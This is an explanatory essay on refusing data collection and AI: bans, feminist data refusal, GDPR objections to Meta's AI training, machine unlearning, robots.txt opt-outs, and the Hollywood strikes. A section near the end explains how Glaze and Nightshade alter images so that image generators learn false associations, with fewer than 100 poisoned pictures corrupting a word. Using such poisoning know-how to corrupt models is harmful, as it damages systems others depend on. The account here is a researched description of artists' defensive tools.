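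The clearest refusals in that collection are 18 bans and moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. City councils adopted nine bans on facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. A council that bans a technology in advance has no failed project to react to, so it is acting on a judgement about what it should allow. But Redden and colleagues caution that some police forces may already have tried facial recognition through outside companies.

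Businesses that buy rather than build AI seldom cite ethics as a reason for not using it. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports 2025 Eurostat figures for firms with 50 to 249 employees, of which 3.45% cited ethical considerations and 10.51% a lack of expertise. These percentages are low apparently because they cover all firms of that size, including those that use AI and those that have never considered it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that only 11.1% of EU firms with ten or more employees had considered AI but were not using it. Of those, 70.31% said they lacked the expertise and 53.61% were unsure about the legal consequences. Deciding not to buy a tool differs from deciding not to build one, but here too skills and law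 come well ahead of ethics.

An organisation's stated reason may also not be its real one. In 2023 Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation. The university's spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it running. The decision could have been ethical, financial or both.

Chappidi and Singh suggest that people who want to stop a harmful system should draw attention to what it will cost, including lawsuits and the expense of dropping it after launch, because organisations that would not listen to an ethical argument may listen to a financial one. This seems sensible for someone trying to win a particular decision, but a refusal based on cost may end if the cost falls. Several of the survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Three reported that it was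 easier to buy a system or hire someone else to build it, including one whose organisation had given up developing its own language model to compete with industry. Such an organisation may still end up using the same kind of technology.

Organisations also bring back systems they dropped under public pressure. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed in Pittsburgh. Johnson and colleagues found that when a city cancelled a contract, the vendor often went on selling the product elsewhere. Laws did not prevent this, because every new policy in their cases banned the use of a technology but not its development. Some AI companies have promised to pause the training of their next model, which none of those laws required.

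## What is feminist data refusal, and how can a refusal create something?

Feminist data refusal is a movement of scholars who object on principle to certain ways of collecting and using data about people. They state in advance which practices they will not take part in and what they intend to do instead. By contrast, organisations that give up an AI system seldom explain why, and researchers who look into it mostly find bad data, high costs or angry customers. The movement's best-known text is the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019).

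The Feminist Data Manifest-NO came out of a workshop that Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia organised at the University of Michigan in August 2019. Ten scholars discussed one another's research on data, gender and technology, then decided to draft a manifesto together. The short version has ten declarations and the full version has 32. Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023) reprinted all 32 in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, and four of them added reflections on what the declarations meant for their own projects.

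### Refusals with commitments attached

Each declaration has two halves, one beginning "we refuse" and the other "we commit". The first is a refusal to assume that the risks of data mean the same thing for everyone, everywhere and at all times, and a commitment to acknowledge how past violence and exploitation have left some communities more exposed than others. If a shop leaks its customers' addresses, most of them will get some junk mail, but one may be hiding from a violent former husband. The average risk to customers would understate the danger to her.

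The fifteenth declaration refuses systems that reduce consent to a single click on the terms of service, after which a company keeps the data for ever. It commits to a model from Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation, under which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific (FRIES). Reversibility is probably the hardest of these to apply to data. Someone can withdraw consent to sex at any moment and the other person can stop, but a company that has sold a photograph to three others can't easily get it back.

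People may also click "accept" because they have no real alternative. In the ninth declaration, the authors refuse ultimatums and blocked access, and commit to making "no" a real option everywhere online. T. L. Cowan, one of the ten authors, opened Adrienne Rich's essay on compulsory heterosexuality in a scholarly database and saw a banner warning that without cookies the experience might not be "seamless". Cowan compares such choices to a school bully who takes a child's lunch either way and lets the child choose only whether to keep the bag.

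Proponents of feminist data refusal call it "generative" partly because of these commitments. They take the idea from Indigenous scholars, including Simpson, and Tuck and Yang, who argue that turning down a state's terms also asserts a different authority. They also think refusal brings people together, because feminists who disagree about a great deal can recognise one another by the inherited injustice they all refuse to pass on.

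Sutherland and colleagues describe a product shaped by refusal, a phone app called Pollution Reporter. A University of Toronto laboratory designed it in 2019 with leaders from Aamjiwnaang First Nation, whose land lies beside the oil refineries of Sarnia, Ontario. The app shows people what companies release and how it affects health, and helps them report leaks to the provincial environment ministry. It collects no data about its users because the designers wanted people to be able to connect illness with pollution without first having to prove that they were ill.

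In the second example, the refusal produced less. Cowan and Jas Rault had a large collection of material from trans, feminist and queer culture, and the collector, the photographer and their university ethics boards had all agreed that they could put it online. They decided not to because many of the people named or pictured had not consented, and they had no way to reach some of them. Instead they set up a site where researchers share stories of how to do such work ethically. Other researchers can learn from the site, but it does not replace the collection.

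### Generation, collection and use

Garcia and several of her co-authors then took the idea to HCI researchers as "critical refusal". Garcia, Sutherland and colleagues organised a conference panel around it, *No* (2020), and *No! Re-imagining Data Practices Through the Lens of Critical Refusal* (Garcia, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) used it to rethink how people work with data. *No! Refusing Harmful Data Practices at Generation, Collection, and Use* (Garcia, Salehi and colleagues) names three stages at which people can refuse.

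Pollution Reporter's designers refused at the generation stage, since the app never creates a record of its users' health. A mother who keeps her baby's pictures off social media refuses at collection, because the pictures exist but the company doesn't get them. Cowan and Rault refused at use, choosing not to publish material they already held.

Refusing early is safer, because nobody can leak or resell a record that does not exist, but it also gives up more. Nobody can use Pollution Reporter to count the people near the refinery who have fallen ill, a number the community might one day want in court. Someone who refuses only when the data is used keeps the choice open, but has to trust whoever holds the data.

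### Four facets of one refusal

Cowan and Rault could refuse because they controlled the collection. Companies or governments already hold most people's data. Zong and Matias write from the standpoint of those people, which is what they mean by refusal "from below".

They also hold that refusing is a form of design. They draw on the social scientist Herbert Simon's definition of a designer as anyone who devises "courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones". Activists who campaign against police face scanning fit this definition because they want different rules, services and relations of power, and they plan how to get them. Zong's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (2024), adds that designers tend to see refusers either as a source of ideas for improving the product or as a problem to solve. If refusers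 are designers with aims of their own, they may not want a better product at all.

Simon's definition of design is broad enough to include planning a wedding, so someone can agree that refusal is design without agreeing to much. The claim is more useful for the questions it raises about how refusals differ. Designers compare options along several dimensions, and Zong and Matias propose four facets for comparing refusals: autonomy, time, power and cost.

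Zong applies them to Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs that IBM published in January 2019 for work on facial recognition. IBM took the pictures from a public dataset of 100 million photos that Yahoo had gathered from Flickr, the photo-sharing site it then owned. People had posted the photos under licences that allowed reuse, but some may never have chosen Flickr and had only moved their albums there when Yahoo closed its own photo service in 2007. After a public outcry, IBM offered to remove pictures on request.

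**Autonomy** concerns whose wishes a refusal takes into account. IBM dealt with people one at a time, but one person may take a photograph, a second may upload it and a third may appear in it, and only the uploader accepted Flickr's licence. People in the dataset also can't speak for people outside it whom the police may later misidentify. A group of people in Illinois made the refusal collective by suing IBM for $5,000 for each person whose rights it had ignored.

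**Time** concerns whether people refuse before or after the harm. IBM's removal offer and the lawsuit both came after other large technology companies had obtained the photos. The threat of damages may deter the next company, but if it does not, the next group of people will have to sue again. San Francisco's refusal was proactive. In 2019 the city became the first in the United States to ban its agencies from buying or using facial recognition.

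**Power** is the ability to change what the data collector does. Taking one face out of a million does not change IBM's business, and Zong argues that the choice is also a trap. If many people of colour withdrew, the systems might recognise them less accurately, and police could still use the systems. If they stayed in, they would be improving a product that a company might sell to immigration authorities. They could escape only by refusing the whole system, which IBM did not let them do.

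**Cost** covers whatever refusers have to give up, such as time, money, safety or friends. Zong rates the cost of the opt-out as low, because it involves filling in a form on a website. But his own account of the procedure suggests it was harder than that. IBM would not tell people whether they were in the dataset, and it asked for an exact copy of every picture they wanted removed. Probably few people managed that. A city ban takes campaigners far more work, but it also benefits residents who never went to a meeting.

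Zong rates bans better than the opt-out on autonomy, time and power, but worse on cost. Every case he examined involved a trade-off of this kind, and he leaves open whether a refusal can be collective, proactive, powerful and low-cost at once.

The facets describe how a refusal works but leave open whether it is justified. For example, parents who organised to keep their town out of a vaccination register could also act together, in advance, effectively and at little cost to themselves. Zong and Matias restrict their framework to refusals by marginalised people, so part of the justification depends on who is refusing, but this doesn't settle whether a refusal is justified when marginalised people disagree with each other.

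### What refusals from below have achieved

DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, gathered 96 documented cases in which people with no control over an algorithm responded to harm from it. They counted 169 responses and sorted them by how people used power. People may protect themselves, put pressure on the system's owner, or build power for later, for example by investigating the system or forming a group. Protection tends to bring relief sooner, but within limits the owner has set. For example, guests who thought Booking.com's hotel scores were too generous tried to bring them down by entering lower ratings, but found that the lowest possible score was 2.5.

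This scheme has a separate category for refusal, in which people damage a system, withhold what it needs or feed it false information. In Arizona, pedestrians slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Waymo was testing on their streets without their consent. Facebook users logged out for a week after misinformation adverts on the site disproportionately targeted Black users. Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps at agreed times so that the software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares.

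The drivers did get higher fares, but the companies went on setting pay by algorithm. Two of the clearest victories in the collection went to groups that did not withdraw from the systems they challenged. When an algorithm worked out A-level results, students could hardly refuse them and still apply to university. They and their teachers protested instead, and the authorities replaced the algorithm's marks with teachers' own. Twitter users who suspected the site's image-cropping program of racial bias tested it together and published what they found, and Twitter changed how it used the program.

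DeVrio and colleagues did not rate how well the responses worked, and they collected only cases that left some record, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They note that leaving is impossible for some people, such as drivers who depend on the app for their income. They also found that the responses came largely from the communities that the algorithms had harmed, so most of the work falls to the people with the most reason to refuse.

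A refusal can also produce a different account of a problem. Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, compared three campaigns that relied on data to different degrees. Seattle clears homeless people's camps in operations that opponents call sweeps. The city's public dashboard lists the shelter offers made and accepted, the camps closed and the amount of "debris" removed (1,056,070 pounds in the last quarter of 2023). Members of Stop the Sweeps go to the camps, help people move and post what they see. They report that workers throw away tents and belongings, and in one case a disabled person's mobility aid. The shelter on offer may be a bed in one large room full of strangers, and many people get no offer.

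Andrus and colleagues call this generative epistemological refusal. It is epistemological because the activists reject the city's idea of what counts as knowledge about homelessness. The dashboard makes the problem seem to be that people turn down shelter, while the activists' posts present it as a lack of suitable places to go. The group has produced this rival account and given practical help on the day of a sweep. Andrus and colleagues think the account puts indirect pressure on the city, but they do not measure that pressure or report an end to the sweeps. They also found no post that mentions the dashboard, so it is their own interpretation that the group is refusing the city's data.

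The South African campaign gives some reason to doubt that better data would have served the group just as well. Activists in Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town, checked the city's sanitation services against its own promises, and officials rejected the findings. After officials rejected a second audit too, the organisers tried to make a third too rigorous to attack. They had three days to gather and analyse the data, and they largely set aside what residents said about the political causes of the failures because they had no figures for it. A guide by a network of South African groups later warned of a "Data Trap", because no amount of data will satisfy officials determined to undermine the findings.

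The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, in the San Francisco Bay Area, kept using data but stopped relying on it alone. Its first map showed that between 1997 and 2013 property speculators had evicted tenants under a law meant for landlords leaving the rental market. Members felt the map missed what eviction had been like for tenants, so they recorded tenants' own histories. They also built EvictorBook, where tenants can look up their building and see their landlord's record of evictions. The project refused less than Stop the Sweeps did, but it gave tenants a tool they can use when they organise against a landlord.

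### Who decides, and who enforces?

The main objection to the *Manifest-No* is that it names no procedure for deciding disputed cases and nobody to enforce the decisions. The writers' own projects illustrate the first problem. The third declaration commits them to laying data to rest when the data no longer serve the people they describe. Tonia Sutherland, writing about digitised records of slavery, concludes that scholars who want to honour Black lives must also let the dead rest. Cifor helped to build a public database of early African American cinema, which covers 303 silent films and 759 people who worked on them, few if any of whom were alive to ask for consent. The database arguably serves them, because it credits people whom film history has neglected. But Cowan and Rault's standard, which requires consent from everyone named, would have stopped it. A researcher deciding whether to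 publish old photographs could cite the manifesto in support of either choice.

The declarations contain a partial reply. In the first, the authors hold that the same use of data harms people differently, and if they are right, one rule for every case would be a mistake. In the twelfth, they commit to the view that "the people most screwed over by data" understand it best, which suggests who should decide, but not how they should settle a disagreement. On enforcement, they refuse to accept that persuading unjust institutions is the only way to bring about change, and they commit to entering universities and companies to open them up. They also refuse the argument that feminist data reform is "too slow" or "too little", but do not answer it. This approach works best where the refusers hold the data or write the software, as with the archive and the app, because a company like IBM can ignore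 a manifesto.

Zong goes further and calls for institutions that make refusal last. He follows the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who argues that vulnerable people should not have to challenge authority alone. Her idea of "informed refusal" is a counterpart to informed consent. One of Zong's examples is Salus Coop, whose members pool their health data for medical research and together set the terms of a licence that researchers have to follow. But a cooperative like this can bargain only over data that its members still control. The faces in IBM's dataset were already public, and most of the people in it did not know each other, so they had no group through which to refuse.

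## Can people refuse to have their personal data used in AI training?

People in Europe can refuse, within limits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives each person a right to object to some uses of their data, even data that is already public, as the faces in IBM's dataset were. Since May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained AI models on the public posts of adult users in the EU unless they object, an arrangement called an opt-out. How useful an opt-out is depends on what people lose by refusing and what their refusal changes, two questions that research ethics faced long before AI.

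### Consent and the price of saying no

Informed consent became a standard of research ethics after the Second World War, when a court at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi camps. Researchers must tell people what a study involves, make sure they understand it, and leave them free to decline. Participants may withdraw at any time without penalty.

Benjamin (2016), in *Informed Refusal*, objects that informed consent ties information to permission, as if people who understood a study would naturally agree to it. She cites earlier research in which 38% of patients in clinical trials said they had joined to comply with their doctor's request. She proposes a counterpart, informed refusal, in which an institution would give people the same information but expect that many might decline, and would make it safe for them to do so.

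Benjamin's clearest case is a pilot project that the UK Border Agency began in 2009. Officials suspected that some asylum seekers who said they were Somali came from Kenya, and asked them for saliva, hair and nails to test their ancestry and where they had lived. Geneticists said the tests could not show anyone's nationality. A senior official wrote that applicants would give all samples voluntarily, but the agency's instructions let caseworkers "draw a negative inference" about the credibility of anyone who refused. Benjamin calls it coercive to offer a choice when one of the options is "automatically penalized". The instructions were slightly milder, since they told caseworkers not to make a refusal the main reason for rejecting a claim, but an applicant facing deportation could hardly rely on that.

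Sethe Hart could refuse more safely. Staff at an American sickle cell clinic repeatedly invited her to enrol her granddaughter in studies. She always declined, and the family kept attending the clinic for 15 years. Staff worried about patients' "trust" and "compliance", but Benjamin thinks they should have asked whether the institution had earned that trust.

In her third case, people may not have understood what they agreed to, though nobody was punished for refusing. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four Khoisan people from southern Africa. Every participant had consented, and ethics boards at three universities had approved the work. A leader of the San, the group the four Khoisan participants belonged to, complained that rural elders with little or no schooling could not have understood such a complex project without help from the San councils.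 At a workshop in 2013, council members asked whether later researchers would need new consent to reuse San data. The geneticists doubted it, because they could not control information once it was public.

### How people object to Meta's training

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose, but people then have a right to object. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data protection authority explained in Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) that AI training on personal data normally requires consent, but that an opt-out can be enough if the data are less sensitive or the purpose is important. Meta holds that an opt-out is enough for its training.

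Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024 and resumed them in Britain that autumn. According to Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models*, the British regulator said it would monitor the training but had not approved it. In the EU, Meta set a start date of 27 May 2025. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta takes public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including old ones. Meta uses them for the AI in its own products and for Llama, a language model that others can download.

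A user objects by logging in and filling in a form, which takes about a minute. Meta has said that it accepts every objection, whether or not the user gives a reason. People who use both Facebook and Instagram have to submit a separate form for each.

A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. The judges accepted the interest Meta relied on, which Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes as an economic one in developing and selling a new AI product. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that they gave weight to Meta's safeguards, the opt-out and Meta's use of only public content. They also allowed the use of sensitive details, such as a user's health or religion, if the user had posted them publicly, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Another law firm, Freshfields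 (2025), found the decision convincing. But the court gave only a provisional view in urgent proceedings, and the parties can still bring a full case.

In August 2025 a second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a Dutch foundation's application because it came too late, and did not decide whether the training was lawful. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are there, had Meta improve its notices and forms. It also required a report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, according to its May 2025 statement. Euronews (2025) reported that several other regulators, including those in Belgium and the Netherlands, advised users to object if they did not want Meta to use their data. A complaint to the Irish regulator was still open in November 2026.

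### Meta's opt-out as a form of consent

Meta gave its account holders fairly clear notice. A judgment of the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) quotes a message telling users that Meta would use all the public information they had shared since creating their accounts. However, someone who appears in a friend's photograph gets no message. The objection form covers only what a user posts, and Judin says Meta will still train on what others post about a person unless the people posting object too. He concludes that people can hardly ever be sure they have kept their data out, even if they delete their accounts. PPC Land reported that the Schleswig-Holstein judges found children's data inevitably gets in when adults post about them, although Meta says it uses only adults' accounts.

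Understanding is harder to achieve. Users can grasp that Meta will train on their holiday photos, but nobody can tell them how the model will later be used, because other companies can adapt Llama for purposes Meta does not control. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for future research, have a similar problem and often ask donors for broad consent. But an ethics committee usually reviews each later biobank study, and no such committee reviews each use of Llama.

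The European form does well on Benjamin's main test, because people who object keep their accounts and don't have to justify themselves. But Meta treats silence as permission, whereas a medical researcher could not enrol people just because they failed to answer a letter. There appears to be no public figure for how many people have objected. A low number would not show that everyone else agreed, since some will have missed the notice or put off the form. Meta's approach is common, as a May 2026 study by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, found that eight of the ten most popular social media platforms switched AI training on by default, according to PPC Land.

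Users outside Europe may have no form for objecting. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, could not find the option from the United States. She found it when she made her computer appear to be in London and then in Belgium, but she read on Meta's site that the form was only for people in certain regions.

In October 2026 Meta announced terms that would have penalised refusal. A business with an account would have had to let Meta use content from its linked websites to develop and train Meta's products. Newspapers had to accept or give up the pages through which they reached readers, and some closed their accounts. The Oslo district court suspended the terms in a case supported by 180 Norwegian media companies. *Så skyddar medier och journalister sitt material mot Metas ai-träning* (Media.nu, 2026) reported the court's finding that Meta was giving publishers no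 real choice. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms* (Cole, 2026) reported that Meta put the terms on hold everywhere in early November. The dispute was mostly about publishers' work, not personal data, but the court's reasoning resembles Benjamin's. The publishers also won something that individual objectors have not, because the hold protects everyone, at least for now, including businesses that never complained.

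### Taking data back out

Under Meta's opt-out from AI training, an objection made after the 26 May 2025 deadline covers only what the user posts from then on, according to consumer advice repeated in *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU. Before the deadline, Iceland's public information site, Ísland.is, warned that posts could become part of training data from which nobody could remove them.

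Removing a person's data from a trained model is difficult because the model does not store each text separately. During training, each text slightly changes many of the model's billions of numerical parameters, and later texts change them again. A company can delete a person's posts from its files, but the only sure way to remove their influence from the model is to train it again without them, which would cost many millions of dollars for a frontier model. In practice, the company can leave the posts out of its next model, but the existing model and any downloaded copies remain unchanged.

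Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining the whole model from scratch. In one approach, developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion request means retraining only one of them. This removes the data's influence completely, but a model trained on a fraction of the data is usually weaker than one trained on all of it, so the approach suits large language models badly. Other methods adjust a finished model, for example by training it to predict the unwanted text badly while keeping its other abilities.

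Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods of this second kind. They then compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, as companies often do to make a model cheaper to run. Before compression, the models that had been adjusted in ways meant to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression they retained 83%, because the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

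*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and stopping the model from producing it. Someone who fears that a chatbot will give out her address may be content with a filter that blocks it, but the filter doesn't help someone who objects to her data being used to train the model.

Her absence would also make almost no difference to what the model can do. Suppose she has written 10,000 posts of 30 words each. That is about 400,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so all her posts would have made up about one part in 40 million. A million people who had written as much would account for less than 3%. Their refusal would matter more in a language such as Icelandic, which has far less text to learn from.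 Her data can still matter a great deal to her, because models sometimes memorise unusual details, such as a phone number that appears several times. An individual objection therefore mainly protects privacy and does very little to limit AI.

Individuals also struggle to prove that a company has used their data. In an Illinois lawsuit over facial data, Meta has argued that the users suing it cannot show that it trained on their photographs, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

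### The case for an opt-out

Research ethics committees can waive consent for studies of existing records when the risk is low and asking everyone is impractical. Cancer registries, for example, would be much less useful if they included only patients who had returned a consent form. Defenders of opt-out rules can argue that AI training is similar because anyone can already read a public post, each person's share of the data is tiny, and a model trained only on volunteers' data might work badly for everyone else, especially speakers of small languages. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, adds that the balance of interests may more easily favour a developer whose training has a wider benefit, such as better security or accessibility.

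This is a good argument for some training. But a research committee is independent and decides before a study starts, whereas a company relying on legitimate interest first weighs the interests itself, and a regulator may review its decision later. The Cologne court also accepted a commercial interest, so Meta did not have to show a public benefit comparable to a cancer registry's. An opt-out is easiest to defend for people who got the notice and had time to object before training began. The argument is weaker for people who appear in other users' posts, because they cannot use the form to keep those posts out.

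EU governments now want the law to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI. The European Commission had proposed an article to this effect, which included a right to object that companies could not override, according to a statement by EAIF (2026). In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies said the article was unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April the member states were still rejecting it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 October, however, the Council, which represents those states, agreed a position that includes a version of it.

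The Austrian privacy group noyb says the Council's text would presume that a developer's interest prevails, even for people who have never been its customers and for data that is decades old (*EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, 2026). Cornelißen sees less of a change, since developers often rely on legitimate interest already and the proposed article would settle a legal dispute about it (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the wider package would maintain "high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but noyb lists Germany among its supporters.

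The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council. Much depends on which right to object the final law includes. The Council's text refers to the existing right, under which a company may keep using someone's data despite an objection if it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's. Meta currently accepts every objection, but under that rule another developer could contest them.

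## How have artists and other creators refused generative AI, and has it worked?

Writers, illustrators and actors who object to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, are protecting their work, whereas people who object to Meta's AI training mostly want to protect information about themselves. Some of these creators want to control who uses their work, some want to be paid for its use, and some want to hold back a technology that could replace them. They have tried opting out, disguising their pictures, striking, and taking their work off the web. Strikes have won them the most control and a lawsuit has won the most money, but no method seems to have weakened a leading model.

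### Asking crawlers to stay away

Developers gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should keep out. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site, but a crawler can ignore the request. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that has to serve as a licensing system.

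EU law adds some weight to the request. It lets anyone mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". Like Meta's form, this reservation is an opt-out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations, as Lawenda explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

In 2023, large numbers of website owners began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind three large collections of training text. In April 2023, almost none of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, more than 5% of it did, as did more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, 26.5% had restrictive rules, compared with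 3.4% of a random sample.

Most of the web has not followed them. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses, and found that between 0.70% (German) and 3.82% (Czech) opted out of AI training. Many site owners may never have made a decision. On the Czech list, 78% of the opt-outs came from companies that write the file for the shops and websites they host. When such a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. The file is therefore not a reliable sign of whether an owner objects to AI training, just as not filling in Meta's form doesn't show agreement. Illustrators often can't set the opt-out themselves, because they show their work on platforms whose files they cannot edit.

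A do-not-train registry lists works instead of websites, which suits those illustrators better. Spawning, a company that the musician Holly Herndon co-founded, let artists search a huge collection of training images for their own pictures and mark them as off limits. Stability AI agreed to leave the marked pictures out of Stable Diffusion 3, its next image generator. By March 2023 the registry held more than 80 million works, but developers who hadn't agreed to honor it could ignore it.

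AI crawlers vary in how well they obey robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers use, all obeyed it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study of AI bots more broadly that found only moderate compliance, partly because some programs posed as another company's crawler. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones.

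The highest figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* put the share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%, and Digiday reported TollBit's figure for the last quarter as 30%. TollBit gains from publishers' alarm about bots, and its totals include bots that open a page to answer a chatbot user's question. OpenAI and Google say these bots need not follow robots.txt because a person requested the page, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file, according to PPC Land. A page opened this way doesn't necessarily end up in training data, so TollBit's figures probably overstate how often training crawlers ignore robots.txt.

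Site owners who don't trust crawlers can have a network company such as Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, refuse the crawlers' connections. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, though Lawenda says only that it began asking the owners of new domains whether to block them. Cloudflare's data from that year may help explain why owners would agree. Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and OpenAI's crawler copied about 1,700. But Liu and colleagues, cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, found that many creators wanted such controls and few used network blocks.

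Opt-outs give creators some control over future crawls but don't affect copies that a developer already has. When developers pay for data, the money tends to go to whoever runs the site. Reddit and Tumblr, for example, decided to sell their users' posts to AI developers.

Opt-outs also seem to have little effect on what models can do. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares 1.5-billion-parameter language models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. The two groups had almost the same general knowledge, but models trained without the major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and more sites have opted out since. Still, the result makes sense, because many websites repeat the same general facts and only a few publish medical research. Obeying opt-outs may also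 change which sources a developer can use. Lawenda cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

### Disguising pictures

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them so that the pictures mislead AI models. A group at the University of Chicago built the best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade.

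Glaze defends an individual artist's style against imitation. An imitator can train an existing image generator a little further on a few dozen of the artist's paintings, then use it to make new pictures in that style. The generator works from a numerical description of each picture, which captures features such as brushwork and colour, rather than from its pixels. Glaze first makes a copy of the painting in a very different style, for example turning a realistic portrait into an abstract splatter. It then finds small changes to the original's pixels, barely noticeable to people, that bring the original's numerical description close to the copy's. A generator trained on the altered painting links the artist's name to the wrong style.

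Shan, Cryan and colleagues, who built Glaze, tested it in 2023 with the help of more than 1,000 artists. They reported that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in ordinary conditions and more than 85% when the imitator tried to get around it.

Nightshade uses the same trick to damage what a model knows about a subject. A Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its numerical description resembles a cat's, so a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the results for one word in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. So few can be enough because, although image generators train on billions of pictures, only a small share of them relate to any given word. The damage spread to related words, and attacks on many words at once made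 the generator worse at pictures in general. The researchers offered Nightshade as a last defence against companies that ignore opt-outs, because those companies would have to weigh the risk of copying altered pictures.

Researchers later found ways to weaken such protection. Artists can do little about this, because they can't alter pictures that other people have already saved, and an imitator can keep a saved picture until there is a better way to remove the protection.

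Disguising pictures therefore gives an artist some temporary control over casual imitators, but it earns her nothing directly. There appears to be no public case of altered pictures damaging a leading image generator, though a developer would have little reason to announce one. One artist whom Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) welcomed the tools because he liked glitch art and hoped that spoiled data would make the generators produce something unexpected.

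### Going on strike

Hollywood's studios needed their writers' labor. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck against the studios for 148 days, according to Rutgers. The union had proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, as VICE reported in *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*.

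The contract that ended the strike fell between those positions. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the terms. A studio may use AI, but it must tell a writer when it gives her AI-generated material, and it can't make her use the software. It also can't give her an AI-generated script and pay her only for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, but the WGA reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

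Film and television actors also went on strike that summer. Their new contract gave them a right to consent to many uses of digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a performer's face, body or voice. But when a member asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not consent to a replica, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, replied in a published answer, "The short answer is yes." This fails Benjamin's test for informed refusal, because an actor who says no can lose the job, a risk that a star can take more easily than an extra.

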